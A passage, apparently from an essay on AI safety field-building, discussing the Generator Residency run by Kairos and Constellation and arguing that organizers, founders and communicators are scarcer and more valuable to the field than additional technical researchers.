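Kairos and Constellation responded with the Generator Residency, a three-month program in summer 2026 for 15 to 30 people. Each resident would carry out a project, such as organizing a conference or building a hiring system for two or three small organizations. Kairos and Constellation stood to benefit from the argument because they were recruiting for the residency, but Habryka independently made a similar point in the dispute about METR. He thought that people who can manage, found organizations or communicate were worth much more to the field than additional technical researchers.

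If they are right, small organizations should worry less about researchers leaving for labs and more about losing the people who hold a team together. These people may also be easier to keep. A lab will pay a great deal for someone who can train a model, but knowing which funders, mentors and young researchers to bring together is worth less to it. In Becker's terms, much of that knowledge is specific to the field. Expected donations from Anthropic's staff make the shortage of such people more pressing, because someone has to turn the money into working projects.

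Small organizations may also be good places to learn this work. Rachel Weinberg, whose story appears in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, took a semester off to study AI safety and decided that research wasn't for her. Before founding The Curve, a conference on AI, she helped run a conference that had to change venues at the last minute. She told Bergal that working on a small, disorganized team had helped her a lot, because people who volunteered for extra work and finished it could get noticed more easily.
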